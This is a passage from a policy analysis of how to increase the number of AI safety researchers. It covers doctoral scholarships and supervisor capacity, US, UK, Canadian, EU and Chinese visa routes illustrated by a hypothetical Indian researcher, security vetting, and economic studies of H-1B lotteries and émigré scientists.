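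Britain's centres for doctoral training do more to produce researchers. Each centre admits a group of students every year, gives them some shared training and divides their supervision among several academics. In 2023 the state research funder, UK Research and Innovation, announced £117 million for 12 new centres in AI, which took their first students in autumn 2024. One, led by the University of York, specialises in safe AI systems. King's College London and Imperial had already set up a centre for safe and trusted AI.

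Both of those centres define safety in their own way. York has long checked that machines such as driverless cars and medical robots won't hurt anyone. That work overlaps only partly with research on models that deceive their users. But if a supervisor leaves for a company, a student at either centre still has other academics and a group of fellow students in the same subject, and so is less likely to have to start again than a student on a single scholarship.

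### The American bill

Congress has been considering the NSF AI Education Act, which would let the National Science Foundation pay for undergraduate and graduate study in AI for up to five years. An earlier version stalled in 2024, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek bigger NSF role in AI education*. Representatives Vince Fong, a Republican, and Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, reintroduced it in September 2025, and Senators Moran and Cantwell introduced the Senate version, the *NSF AI Education Act of 2026*, in March 2026. The House science committee unanimously approved the House version in June 2026, according to *Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (2026), from Fong's office.

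The Lobby News' *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* lists votes by the full House and the Senate as pending. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (2025) had very little to do with safety. It would have let the National Science Foundation favour students who were learning to teach AI or to apply it in manufacturing and agriculture. Students would also have had to show "a commitment to a career in advancing the field of artificial intelligence", which would be hard to promise for someone who wanted to slow the field down. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026) removed both provisions. It covers seven kinds of AI study, including "assessment", which could include testing models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't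 reserve any money for such testing. Only citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply.

The bill authorises about $1.06 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, which is no more than the law allowed for 2025. That amount covers scholarships and all of the foundation's other work under the same section of the law, including AI research. The bill doesn't set a number of scholarships, and Congress would have to approve the spending separately.

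Its plan for evaluation is also weak. The foundation would have to report to Congress within seven years, and the bill suggests measuring the number of students, the share who finish and the share who find work in a related field. Almost any scholarship for able students would look successful by those measures. The foundation already has the records it would need to compare students who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as Graddy-Reed and colleagues did. Better still, it could choose among equally good applicants by lottery, as Romer suggested for science fellowships in 2001.

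The foundation's existing fellowship has become less predictable. It made 2,555 awards in 2023 and 2,036 in 2024, according to College Help Guide's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship 2026 Awards*. In 2025 it announced 1,000, then added 500 honourable mentions after protests, and in 2026 it made 2,500. Granted AI's *NSF Moved the GRFP Deadline Three Weeks Earlier* puts the target for the next competition at 1,500. Neither students nor the departments deciding how many people to admit can plan around a programme that halves or more than doubles within a year or two. Keeping this programme steady might do as much for the supply of scientists as passing the new bill.

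### Doctorates paid for by charities

Charities can pay for doctorates on condition that the research is about safety. The best-known example is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. The fellowship is named after the cryptocurrency founder whose donation funds it. It pays fees and, at universities in the United States, Britain or Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year plus $10,000 a year for research expenses. Students of any nationality can apply, but it supports only a few new people each year.

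| Scheme | Places | What it pays | Foreign students | Limited to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spärck scholarships | Probably up to 100 a year | One year's fees and £20,780 to £22,780 | Eligible | No |
| UK doctoral centres in AI | 12 centres | Fees and a stipend for a doctorate | Eligible for a minority of places | In a few centres |
| NSF graduate fellowship | 2,500 in 2026 | $159,000 over three years | Only permanent residents | No |
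| NSF AI Education Act | Not set, as the bill isn't yet law | Up to five years' fees and stipend | Only permanent residents | No |
| Vitalik Buterin fellowship | A few a year | Fees, $40,000 a year and research expenses | Eligible | Yes |

None of the studies above tested a fellowship limited to one subject. A safety fellowship can be worthwhile without creating an additional doctorate, because it can move someone into safety from another part of AI. A student who has already started a doctorate could switch within weeks. To change more careers, a charity should consider strong machine learning students whose supervisors would let them switch, as well as applicants already set on AI safety.

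Portable funding helps such students because they don't have to wait for a professor to win a grant on the right subject. It also gives them a few years to criticise AI companies without depending on them for a salary. But the Future of Life Institute can't count on keeping them afterwards, because its award doesn't require them to work in return, and a doctorate in AI safety makes them attractive to the same companies that recruit from safety fellowships.

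### The number of supervisors

More scholarships produce more doctorates only if there are enough supervisors. The one-for-one estimate is an average over all of science, from seven decades in which universities were mostly expanding. It could easily be too high for AI safety, where few professors work on the subject and companies compete to hire them.

If a professor supervises five students at a time and each takes five years, an average of one finishes each year. Producing 50 more safety doctorates a year would therefore require 50 more professors, or the equivalent time from existing ones. If a charity pays for 250 students without adding supervisors, universities have to give each student less attention or turn other students away. Turning others away may suit the charity if those students would have worked on something less useful, but it doesn't increase the total number of people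 in AI.

Most new AI PhDs don't stay in universities to become supervisors. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 71% of 2022 AI PhD graduates from American and Canadian universities went to industry, up from 41% in 2011, and only a fifth went to universities. Companies also hire established professors. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities went on to start fewer AI companies. Their study measured entrepreneurship, but losing a research supervisor probably harms students at least as much.

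Universities can't match company salaries, but an AI professor may also leave because a company has far more computing power, or because teaching and grant applications take up half the week at the university. A funder could pay for computing and relief from teaching, which would cost much less than matching a salary in the millions. A researcher could also work part-time at each, spending four days a week at a company and one at a university, and still supervise a student or two, although those students may hesitate to criticise the company.

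Charities could tie funding for students to new academic posts, much as the 1958 act tied fellowships to growing departments. A charity might, for example, fund five doctorates at a university that creates a permanent chair in AI safety. The university would be paying for the chair for decades, so it would need some assurance that the charity would keep funding students after the first group graduates. For a charity that wants results sooner, the cheapest option is probably to fund students whose professors already work on safety and have room for one more. Before announcing the number of places, it could ask those professors how many students they can take.

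## The visa rules that safety researchers face

A charity can fund a doctorate or a job only for someone who can legally live and work near the supervisor. Many AI safety organisations are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and many of their potential recruits come from elsewhere. International students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates at American universities in the past decade, according to Myers. American visa rules changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and courts blocked some of the changes. As of early December 2026, a foreign researcher's prospects depend heavily on whether they are already in the country and whether the employer is a research nonprofit.

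### Student work permits and exchange visits

Foreign students with an American degree can work for 12 months in a job directly related to their subject under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can add 24 months. The work permit costs around $500 and can take a few months to arrive. It doesn't tie graduates to one employer, and the full three years is enough time for a fellowship, a first job and several attempts at a longer visa.

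The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs most of the immigration system, wants to make Optional Practical Training (OPT) far more expensive. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a rule DHS proposed in October, would charge $70,000 for the first period of work and $30,000 for each later one. The university would have to pay but could pass the cost on to the student or employer, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees* (2026). If a graduate used OPT for a 12-week MATS fellowship, the fee would be $70,000 and the stipend $19,200.

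The government argues in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) that schools and employers have used OPT for fraud and cheap labour. Some surely have, but the flat fee would also apply to honest graduates, and it would matter most to those whose employers can't afford to cover it. The current terms apply until DHS issues a final rule.

Two court rulings in November favoured foreign students. A judge struck down a rule that would have limited most student stays to four years, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). A doctorate takes about five years, so a typical doctoral student would have had to apply for an extension before finishing. A day later, another judge suspended guidance that had stopped students from taking optional internships for credit, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules*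 (2026). The government may still appeal.

The J-1 exchange visa is open to visiting researchers and trainees without an American degree, so it suits a short fellowship. The host must be a sponsor approved by the State Department or work through one, which is awkward for a small charity. Fees come to about $400. The sponsor's paperwork and the consulate interview can take from weeks to several months. Holders can do only the work their sponsor has approved, and applicants have to show that they intend to go home afterwards. Some holders, mainly people with government funding or skills their own country has listed as scarce, must spend two years at home before they can get an H-1B or a green card.

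### The H-1B

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates. The employer applies, and the job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject. The visa usually lasts three years, and the employer can renew it for another three. Employers compete for 65,000 new places a year, plus 20,000 for people with an American master's degree or doctorate. Universities, government research organisations and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from these limits (DHS, *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners*, 2025) and can apply at any time of year.

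The exemption from the H-1B cap is very useful to AI safety organisations. METR, for example, has told applicants that it can probably sponsor an exempt H-1B. But research has to be a fundamental activity of the organisation, so a nonprofit that mainly lobbies, runs courses or supports founders may have to compete with companies for a capped visa. A researcher who leaves METR for an AI company normally has to go through the selection process for a capped visa, which makes it easier for exempt nonprofits to keep their staff.

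Everyone else registers in March for a job that starts in October. When it had too many registrations, the government used to choose at random. Since February 2026 it has weighted the draw by salary, giving each candidate one to four entries depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area.

If the four salary bands contain equal numbers of candidates and there are places for half of all candidates, the chances of selection from the lowest band to the highest are 26%, 45%, 59% and 70%. Someone in the highest band gets four entries but has less than four times the lowest band's chance, because nobody can win twice. There is now less competition, however, because registrations fell by nearly 40% after the change, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026).

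Junior staff at charities will often be in the lowest band, because AI companies push up the salaries they are compared with. The median salary in H-1B filings is $98,000 at one long-established safety charity (Ellis' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*) and $120,000 at another (Ellis' *Center for AI Safety*). Both are research organisations and so may be exempt from the draw, but a policy charity with the same salaries might not be. The Labor Department has also proposed changing the minimum wages for H-1B workers so that employers have less reason to replace Americans with cheaper staff (Federal Register's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026)). That could price out some junior posts altogether.

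### The $100,000 fee

Ordinary government fees for an H-1B come to about $3,380 for most employers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and around $1,000 for a research nonprofit. A decision can take months, or 15 working days for about $3,000 more. In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 payment for new petitions, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). It applies mainly to people outside the United States. Universities and nonprofits that are exempt from the annual limit must still pay it unless DHS grants an exception, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025).

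On 8 June 2026, a federal judge in a case brought by 20 states ruled that the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas was unlawful (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026)). The order was on hold four days later (University of Michigan's *Federal Judge Blocks $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visa Applications* (2026)). In July, an appeals court let the order take effect again while the government appeals. Trump then extended the fee to September 2027 despite the order.

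Nobody knows whether the court's order covers the extension. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) notes that the new proclamation doesn't mention the rulings. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) expects the government to argue that it can start collecting the fee again, and expects more lawsuits if it does. A charity that plans to hire someone from abroad in 2027 should probably allow for having to pay it.

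In August, DHS proposed a second charge through the normal rulemaking process. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) sets it at $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. It would exempt universities and research nonprofits, so the two charges would affect different people. USCIS, the DHS agency that decides applications, confirms the exemption in *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*.

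| Employer and candidate | $100,000 payment, if courts allow it | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofit, candidate abroad | Yes | No |
| Research nonprofit, candidate already in the US | No | No |
| Company or policy charity, candidate abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Company or policy charity, candidate already in the US | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the policy charity is subject to the annual limit and that candidates already in the country can change their visa status without leaving. An AI company can afford $200,000 for a researcher it wants badly, but paying that much could mean one fewer hire for a charity with ten staff.

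The H-1B also ties workers closely to their employers. People who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) reports a proposal that would make some of them removable immediately. This is a particular problem in AI safety, where a small organisation may close because it fails to get one grant. Another proposal would let officials reconsider each extension from scratch even if nothing about the job has changed. According to Mint's *DHS proposes new H-1B extension rule* (2026), DHS expects this to produce about 6,000 more requests for evidence a year, among the roughly 208,000 petitions it could affect.

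### Extraordinary ability and national interest

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual limit and requires no degree. Applicants need a major international prize or evidence under at least three of eight headings:

- prizes
- membership of selective associations
- press coverage of their work
- judging other people's work
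- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation
- high pay

Officials then decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is near the top of the field.

The O-1A also involves employer ties, because an employer or agent has to apply. But it avoids both of the large H-1B charges, and demand for it has grown. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes lawyers' warnings about services that offer to build up a client's profile.

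The EB-1A green card gives permanent residence to much the same kind of person. Applicants can file for themselves and usually have to meet three of ten criteria. *For me, not thee* (Keller, 2026) reports that approvals fell from 75% of decisions in the last months of the Biden administration to 32% by mid-2026. DHS says it has restored proper vetting. Finn Reynolds of the immigration data company Lawfully attributes about half of the increase in refusals to stricter scrutiny and the rest to weaker applications, some of them written with AI. One critic said officials were "killing AI entrepreneurs" (Hindustan Times, *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’*, 2026).

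The national interest waiver, part of the EB-2 category, lets people get a green card without a job offer. Applicants need an advanced degree or exceptional ability. They also have to show that their work matters nationally, that they are well placed to do it, and that the country benefits from waiving the job offer requirement. AI safety research fits the national importance test quite well. But applicants born in India face a long queue, because each country's share of green cards is limited. In January 2026, Indian-born applicants receiving EB-2 green cards had applied around 2013, and those receiving green cards in the separate EB-1 category had applied around early 2023.

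The fees below are approximate and leave out lawyers, who often cost more than the government does.

| American route | Main requirement | Government fees | Usual wait | Tied to an employer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | An American degree | $500 | A few months | No, but the work must match the degree |
| J-1 | An approved exchange sponsor | $400 | Weeks to months | To the sponsor's programme |
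| H-1B, research nonprofit | A degree and a job that needs it | $1,000, plus $100,000 for some candidates abroad if courts allow it | Months, or 15 working days for $3,000 more | Yes |
| H-1B, other employers | The same, plus selection | $3,400, plus the large charges above | March to October | Yes |
| O-1A | A major prize or three of eight criteria | $500 to $1,700 | Months, or 15 working days for $3,000 more | Yes, or to an agent |
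| EB-1A | A major prize or three of ten criteria | $2,500 | About three years for Indians | No |
| National interest waiver | An advanced degree or exceptional ability, and work of national importance | $2,500 | More than a decade for Indians | No |

Even an approved applicant may wait longer for a green card interview at a consulate. Pabian Law (2026) reports worldwide delays while officers receive new training on how to judge whether applicants might come to depend on public benefits.

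### One researcher's options in the United States

Kavya is a hypothetical researcher in Bengaluru. She has a four-year degree in computer science from an Indian university, two papers at machine learning conferences and no doctorate. A charity in Berkeley offers her a four-month fellowship. Near the end of it, a research nonprofit with 12 staff offers her a job at $120,000 a year.

An Indian researcher without an American degree can't use Optional Practical Training (OPT) to work in the US. A J-1 visa would cover a fellowship at a charity if the charity could find a sponsor in time. The rule that requires some J-1 holders to return home for two years probably wouldn't apply to her if the fellowship were privately funded, because India was removed in December 2024 from the list of countries whose skill shortages trigger the rule. If a nonprofit promised her a job before her visa interview,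 though, she would find it harder to convince the consulate that she meant to go home.

The nonprofit's best plan is to apply for an exempt H-1B while Kavya is still in Berkeley and ask for a change of status. It would pay about $1,000 in government fees, or $4,000 with a fast decision, and neither of the large charges would apply. If she flies home before the decision, for example for a wedding in May, the nonprofit may owe $100,000, which is ten months of her salary.

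If the employer were a policy charity without the exemption, it would have to register her for the draw in March, probably with one entry, and she couldn't start until October, months after her fellowship had ended.

An O-1A would be difficult. Her two papers should meet the requirement for scholarly articles, and if she has reviewed papers for a conference, that may count as judging. She still needs a third kind of evidence, and the remaining criteria fit a young field badly. AI safety has few well-known prizes. Citations take years to accumulate, and much of the research on dangerous capabilities appears in reports and blog posts that few academics cite. Her employer may be too new to count as distinguished, and $120,000 isn't high pay for someone who could work on AI products. An engineer at a large AI company with a much higher salary and a press profile would meet several of these criteria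 more easily.

Confidential work is also hard to use as evidence in a visa application. A security specialist who stopped an attack on model weights may not be able to tell an immigration officer about it. A good letter from a respected expert helps, but it has to explain to someone outside the field why the work was important.

Kavya's bachelor's degree is enough for an H-1B, but a self-taught security engineer would generally need three years of relevant experience for each missing year of university, or 12 years in place of a four-year degree. For a national interest waiver, Kavya would need a master's degree or five years of increasingly responsible work after her bachelor's. Her fellowship counts as experience but not as a qualification. Even if she got the waiver, her wait for a green card might be longer than her planned career.

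### Britain, Canada, Europe and China

Other countries charge less and mostly decide faster. The figures below use 2025 rates where fees change every year.

| Route | Main requirement | Government fees | Usual wait | Tied to an employer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent visa | Endorsement as a leader or potential leader, or a qualifying research post or grant | £766, plus £1,035 a year for health care | Up to 8 weeks for endorsement, then about 3 for the visa | No |
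| Canada, Express Entry | Enough points for age, education, language and skilled work | About C$1,500 | About 6 months after an invitation | No |
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | A job offer in a listed technical occupation | C$1,000 for the employer, plus a permit fee | A few weeks | Yes |
| EU Blue Card | A degree or, in computing, three years' experience, plus a job above a minimum salary | Usually €100 to €200 | Up to 90 days | Mostly in the first year |
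| EU researcher permit | A research host and a degree that gives access to doctoral study | Varies by country | Up to 90 days | To the host |
| China's K visa | A science or technology degree from a recognised university, or research or teaching work at one | Ordinary visa fee | Not published | No employer needed to apply |

Three years on the UK Global Talent visa would cost Kavya £3,871, most of it for health care and payable in advance. The refunds the British minister promised would matter more to a researcher on a fellowship stipend than to an AI company's recruit. Kavya would also have to convince an endorsing body of her promise, and the academic bodies usually expect a doctorate or equivalent research experience. A qualifying grant or research fellowship can replace that assessment of her promise. British funders could help people like her by making sure AI safety fellowships qualify,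 which would be cheaper than creating a new visa.

Canada would give her points for her age, degree and English, but she would need at least a year of skilled work to enter the main pool. Whether she was then invited to apply would depend on who else was in it. An EU Blue Card may be the easiest permit for her to get. Germany, for example, accepts recent graduates with just a bachelor's degree and a salary of about €46,000. Her obstacle would be finding a job, because the EU has far fewer AI safety organisations than Berkeley or London.

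China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young scientists and technologists. Kavya may well qualify, although the government has published few details about age limits or what work holders can do. Myers reports that senior AI researchers in China must now tell the government when they want to travel abroad, which could put off people who don't want to commit to staying.

### Fellowships closed to people without a work permit

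Some fellowships require an existing right to work. In its 2025 advertisements, Anthropic required fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and said it couldn't sponsor their visas. Kavya would have been ineligible however good her papers were. MATS has helped some fellows enter as business visitors, but visitor status doesn't permit an ordinary job, so this route works only for a short programme of study or independent research.

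Programmes have practical reasons for not sponsoring visas. A visa can take longer than the time between the offer and the start date, and if the consulate refuses it, the mentor may have nobody to supervise. Small programmes often have no one who knows immigration law. But Anthropic spends roughly $125,000 on each fellow and sponsors visas for ordinary employees, so cost alone is a weak excuse for a large company.

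As a result, researchers in India, Africa and Latin America often complain that most openings are closed to them before anyone reads their work. The complaint is broadly fair for in-person jobs and fellowships, though there is no good count of how many are closed. It can also apply to Europeans who want to work in America. In Europe, however, EU citizens have an advantage because they can take a job anywhere in the bloc, including at the AI Office.

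A researcher who can't take up a fellowship because of a visa rule also has no mentor to recommend them for the next post, so a rule meant for a four-month visit can keep them out of the field for years.

### Proposed reforms

The quickest reform would be new guidance on how officials should judge safety work. USCIS could accept admission to a highly selective fellowship as evidence of an award, or count a researcher's test as an original contribution if a government has adopted it. It could do this without Congress, as the Biden administration did when it made the O-1 easier to get for people with AI skills. But a later administration can withdraw guidance just as quickly. EB-1A approvals have also fallen although the criteria have not changed, which shows how much depends on how officials apply them.

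A dedicated AI visa would last longer but would need a new law. Myers proposes a separate green card category for AI workers, similar to the one for religious workers. NSCAI suggested that the National Science Foundation identify critical technologies every three years and that DHS admit students, researchers and entrepreneurs in those fields. Either plan could help Kavya if it let her avoid the queue for Indians. Neither is limited to safety. A quota for safety work would have the same problem as a scholarship for it, since someone would have to decide which jobs count.

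Immigration difficulties seem worse in the United States than elsewhere. Myers cites a finding that 60% of foreign AI PhDs in America reported them, compared with 12% of those in other countries. NSCAI wanted the government to let H-1B and O-1 workers change jobs more easily and to issue more than 326,000 green cards that it had failed to use by 2009. Easier job changes would be especially useful in AI safety, where a researcher may need to leave a company to criticise it. The administration's plan to shorten the grace period would make changing jobs harder.

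Exempting research nonprofits from the $100,000 payment would be a narrower change. DHS has already accepted the principle of such an exemption in its proposed fee. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, reports that the government also plans to revise which universities and nonprofits are exempt from the annual limit. Such plans are often abandoned, but losing the exemption from the limit would probably harm AI safety more than any other change described here, because nonprofits would have to enter the visa lottery and could face both the $100,000 payment and the proposed DHS fee.

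Training hubs abroad avoid the visa problem while training lasts. Interest is high, since the Cape Town fellowship had roughly a hundred applicants for each place. The $100,000 that a charity might pay to bring in one person would cover 12-week stipends for five MATS fellows, and probably for more at Indian living costs. Mentors could work with fellows remotely or visit for a few weeks. But a hub also needs local employers or remote posts, because training people for jobs they can't legally take would only delay the problem.

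A charity can hire Kavya to work remotely from Bengaluru, usually within weeks, through a company that handles Indian payroll and tax. London is four and a half to five and a half hours behind India, which leaves a few hours of shared working time. Berkeley is about 13 hours behind, so someone has to work early or late. Remote work is least suitable for beginners who need a lot of supervision and for jobs that involve secret material. A visa may not be worth the trouble for an independent researcher who mostly uses public models.

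A cheaper idea is a shared visa office for AI safety charities. Most sponsor so few people that each has to learn the rules from the beginning. The two charities in the Ellis records filed a total of five H-1B wage forms in 2025. One experienced lawyer could handle such cases for the whole field and warn people like Kavya when not to leave the country.

### Vetting, citizenship and clearance

The case for strict vetting is that some safety researchers handle material that foreign governments want. Researchers who test an unreleased model may have access to its weights, and those who study its ability to design weapons may learn how to design them. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies.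 A government can also pressure even an honest researcher through relatives at home.

Many government jobs are closed to foreigners. American federal agencies generally hire only citizens, and normally only citizens can get a full security clearance. CyberAICorps scholarships are also open to permanent residents, but Kavya does not qualify. Britain is more open, because Commonwealth citizens with the right to work there can take most civil service jobs, so she could apply to the AI Security Institute. But the clearance for more sensitive posts normally requires several years' residence in Britain, so she might have to start on less sensitive work.

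Critics of the security case argue that nationality predicts very little about a particular person and that a check at the border comes too early. Google hired Ding in 2019, and he began copying files in 2022. Limits on who can download files, and alerts when somebody copies them, protect against theft by both citizens and foreigners, including hackers who can steal files without entering the country. Remote hiring needs similar care, because North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies.

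Most safety research doesn't need access to secrets. Anthropic's fellows mainly use public tools, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems. Applying the rules for guarding model weights to these fellows would protect very little and exclude many of them. It would be more sensible to match the checks to the access, with only an identity check for work on public models, background checks for work on unreleased ones, and clearance for classified tests. A foreign researcher could then earn more access after a few years.

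Vetting can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with spying. In December 2025, the State Department reportedly told consular officers to check H-1B applicants for past work in content moderation, fact-checking and online safety, on the theory that such people may have helped to censor Americans. An officer reading a CV could easily mistake a researcher whose job was to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers for one of them.

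## Natural experiments on the migration of scientists

Easier visas help AI safety only if the people who move do more useful work than they would have done at home, and don't just take jobs that others would have done equally well. Comparing migrants with people who stayed behind can't settle either point. Governments and employers choose migrants partly for their ability, so someone with an O-1A visa would probably publish more than a rejected applicant even if moving had no effect. Comparisons between firms have a similar problem. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) found that American firms with H-1B workers employ more people, patent more and pay better than other firms. The foreign workers may be the reason, or successful firms may be more likely to hire them.

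Natural experiments can separate these explanations. In a visa lottery, chance determines which of several similar employers gets a worker. When a government cuts a quota, economists can compare employers that relied heavily on visas with employers that hardly used them, as long as the two groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates. When a dictatorship expels its scientists, they arrive abroad for reasons unrelated to how promising their field was in the country that received them.

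### Firms that won the H-1B lottery

Doran and colleagues studied 2,750 firms that entered small H-1B lotteries in 2005 and 2006. Firms that submit more applications usually win more visas, so the researchers had to separate luck from the number of applications. If a firm submits n applications and a share p of all applications win, it can expect pn visas. A firm that wins w visas has w − pn "chance wins". For example, with four applications and even odds, a firm that wins three visas has one chance win, and a firm that wins none has minus two.

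Each additional H-1B visa displaced about 1.5 other workers in the following year, so a firm that won the visa lottery ended up slightly smaller than if it had lost. One newcomer can replace more than one colleague by working longer hours, perhaps in the hope of a green card. Patents didn't clearly rise over the next eight years, although there was some evidence of higher profits. Most H-1B applications at the time were for programming and systems work, and the pay was often closer to that of support staff than software engineers. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) found that more recent H-1B recruits earned about 15% less than comparable Americans, so saving money is probably still one reason firms want the visas.

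Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, found a more favourable result from the lottery of April 2007, when employers submitted 123,480 applications in two days for 65,000 visas. Across about 20,000 firms, each win raised employment by 0.83 workers, and the effect lasted at least five years. In firms with fewer than ten staff, the increase was one worker. But most of the additional staff had no degree. Each win added only about 0.3 foreign-born graduates and hardly changed the number of American-born graduates, so an extra visa added far less than one researcher to a firm on average. Some losing firms probably hired immigrants by other routes, and some winners may have kept fewer of the immigrants they already had.

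Start-ups seem to gain the most. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner (2021), in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor*, examined four years in which every visa under the quota was allocated by lottery. The start-ups applied for only 2.5 visas each on average, so a single win or loss mattered. When the share of applications a start-up won was one standard deviation higher, its chance of getting outside investment within three years rose by 4.4 percentage points, from about 44%. Its chance of being listed on the stock market or sold rose by 1.4 points, from about 10%, and its patents rose by 5.8%. Going from winning no applications to winning all of them is a change of at least two standard deviations, so the full effect would be at least twice as large.

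Funding improved mainly among start-ups that offered their foreign recruits high pay for the job, which suggests these firms wanted rare skills more than cheap labour. An earlier version of the paper found that winners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to go public within five years, according to the think tank ITIF (2020).

### Why the lottery studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that firms entered the lotteries in different positions. In 2005 and 2006 the government accepted applications in order of arrival, and held a lottery only among those that arrived on the day the quota ran out. By then, 63% of the firms in the main 2005 lottery had already obtained at least one visa that season, and the average was nearly 19. Doran and colleagues therefore mostly measured the effect of an additional visa on a firm that already had some, whereas a firm that lost in 2007 could be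 left with none.

Dimmock and colleagues add that an employer who badly needed a worker would have applied well before the last day. Doran and colleagues have a partial answer. The last-day firms had patented more than earlier applicants and sought more educated, higher-paid workers, which should have made an effect on innovation easier to find. But about 4% of applications won in the main 2005 lottery and 98% in the main 2006 one, which left little random variation for estimating an effect.

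The choice of lottery can't fully explain the gap between the estimates, because Doran and colleagues also examined the 2007 draw and found that each win raised employment by about 0.36 workers. Neither they nor Mahajan and colleagues had records of that year's losing applications, so both teams inferred them from a form that employers file earlier with the Labor Department, and they cleaned the data in different ways. Mahajan and colleagues' estimate of 0.83 is within the margin of error of the 0.36 estimate, so the two studies of 2007 may not conflict.

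A safety charity with eight staff and one foreign candidate is more like the small firms and start-ups than a consultancy hiring its twentieth programmer. But a start-up that makes a good hire can grow by winning customers and investors, while a charity needs a donor to agree to fund its growth. Research nonprofits don't enter the H-1B lottery, so none of these estimates comes from employers like METR.

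### Jobs that moved abroad

A company that can't bring someone to America may employ them elsewhere. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied American multinationals after the annual H-1B quota fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that had depended on H-1B workers then increased their employment abroad by 27% more than companies that hadn't, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The companies that had depended on H-1B workers were also more likely to start research in countries where they had done none before. Much of the growth was in India and China, where many of the workers came from, and in Canada, which had looser immigration rules.

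The technology crash of the early 2000s may have hit the same companies especially hard, so the quota cut alone would be doubtful evidence. But Glennon found a similar pattern in the 2007 and 2008 lotteries. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) reports the published estimate of 0.42 people hired abroad for every application that lost. The revised version of *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* puts the figure at 0.9 for the most globalised companies.

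Workers can also move without their employer. In 2017 the first Trump administration tightened H-1B rules, and denials rose by 41% in one quarter. In a study described by the Congressional Research Service, the economists Brinatti and Guo estimate that Canada received one more application for permanent residence for every four American denials. The Canadian firms most affected also hired one more Canadian-born worker for every two additional immigrants, though their Canadian-born staff earned less than before.

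| Study | Employers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | 2,750 firms, most of which already had new visas that season | Each win displaced about 1.5 other workers and had no clear effect on patents |
| Mahajan and colleagues | About 20,000 firms that had no new visas yet that season | Each win added 0.83 workers in total |
| Dimmock and colleagues | Start-ups | Luckier firms had more investment, patents and successful exits |
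| Glennon | Multinationals | Each loss added about 0.4 jobs abroad |

All these results are about individual employers, not a whole field. A worker displaced by one firm may find an equally good job at another, and a safety researcher who loses a post to a foreigner may fill a vacancy elsewhere.

Stricter American immigration rules would probably affect AI companies and AI safety charities differently. A company with a London office can put a researcher there, so some of its safety work would move abroad but still get done. A charity whose only office is in Berkeley would have to hire the researcher remotely or not at all.

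### Chemists who fled Germany

Studies of scientists are more relevant to AI safety. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants of Jewish descent, including university professors. By 1941 it had removed 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, and 26 of the 93 resumed their careers in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 fields of invention in which German Jewish émigré chemists held American patents with 106 in which other German chemists held patents but the émigrés did not. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

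Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from what all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever they later went. The Nazis didn't base the dismissals on the prospects of American chemistry, so this prediction should avoid the bias. The estimate rose to 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimates fall after accounting for trends that had already begun.

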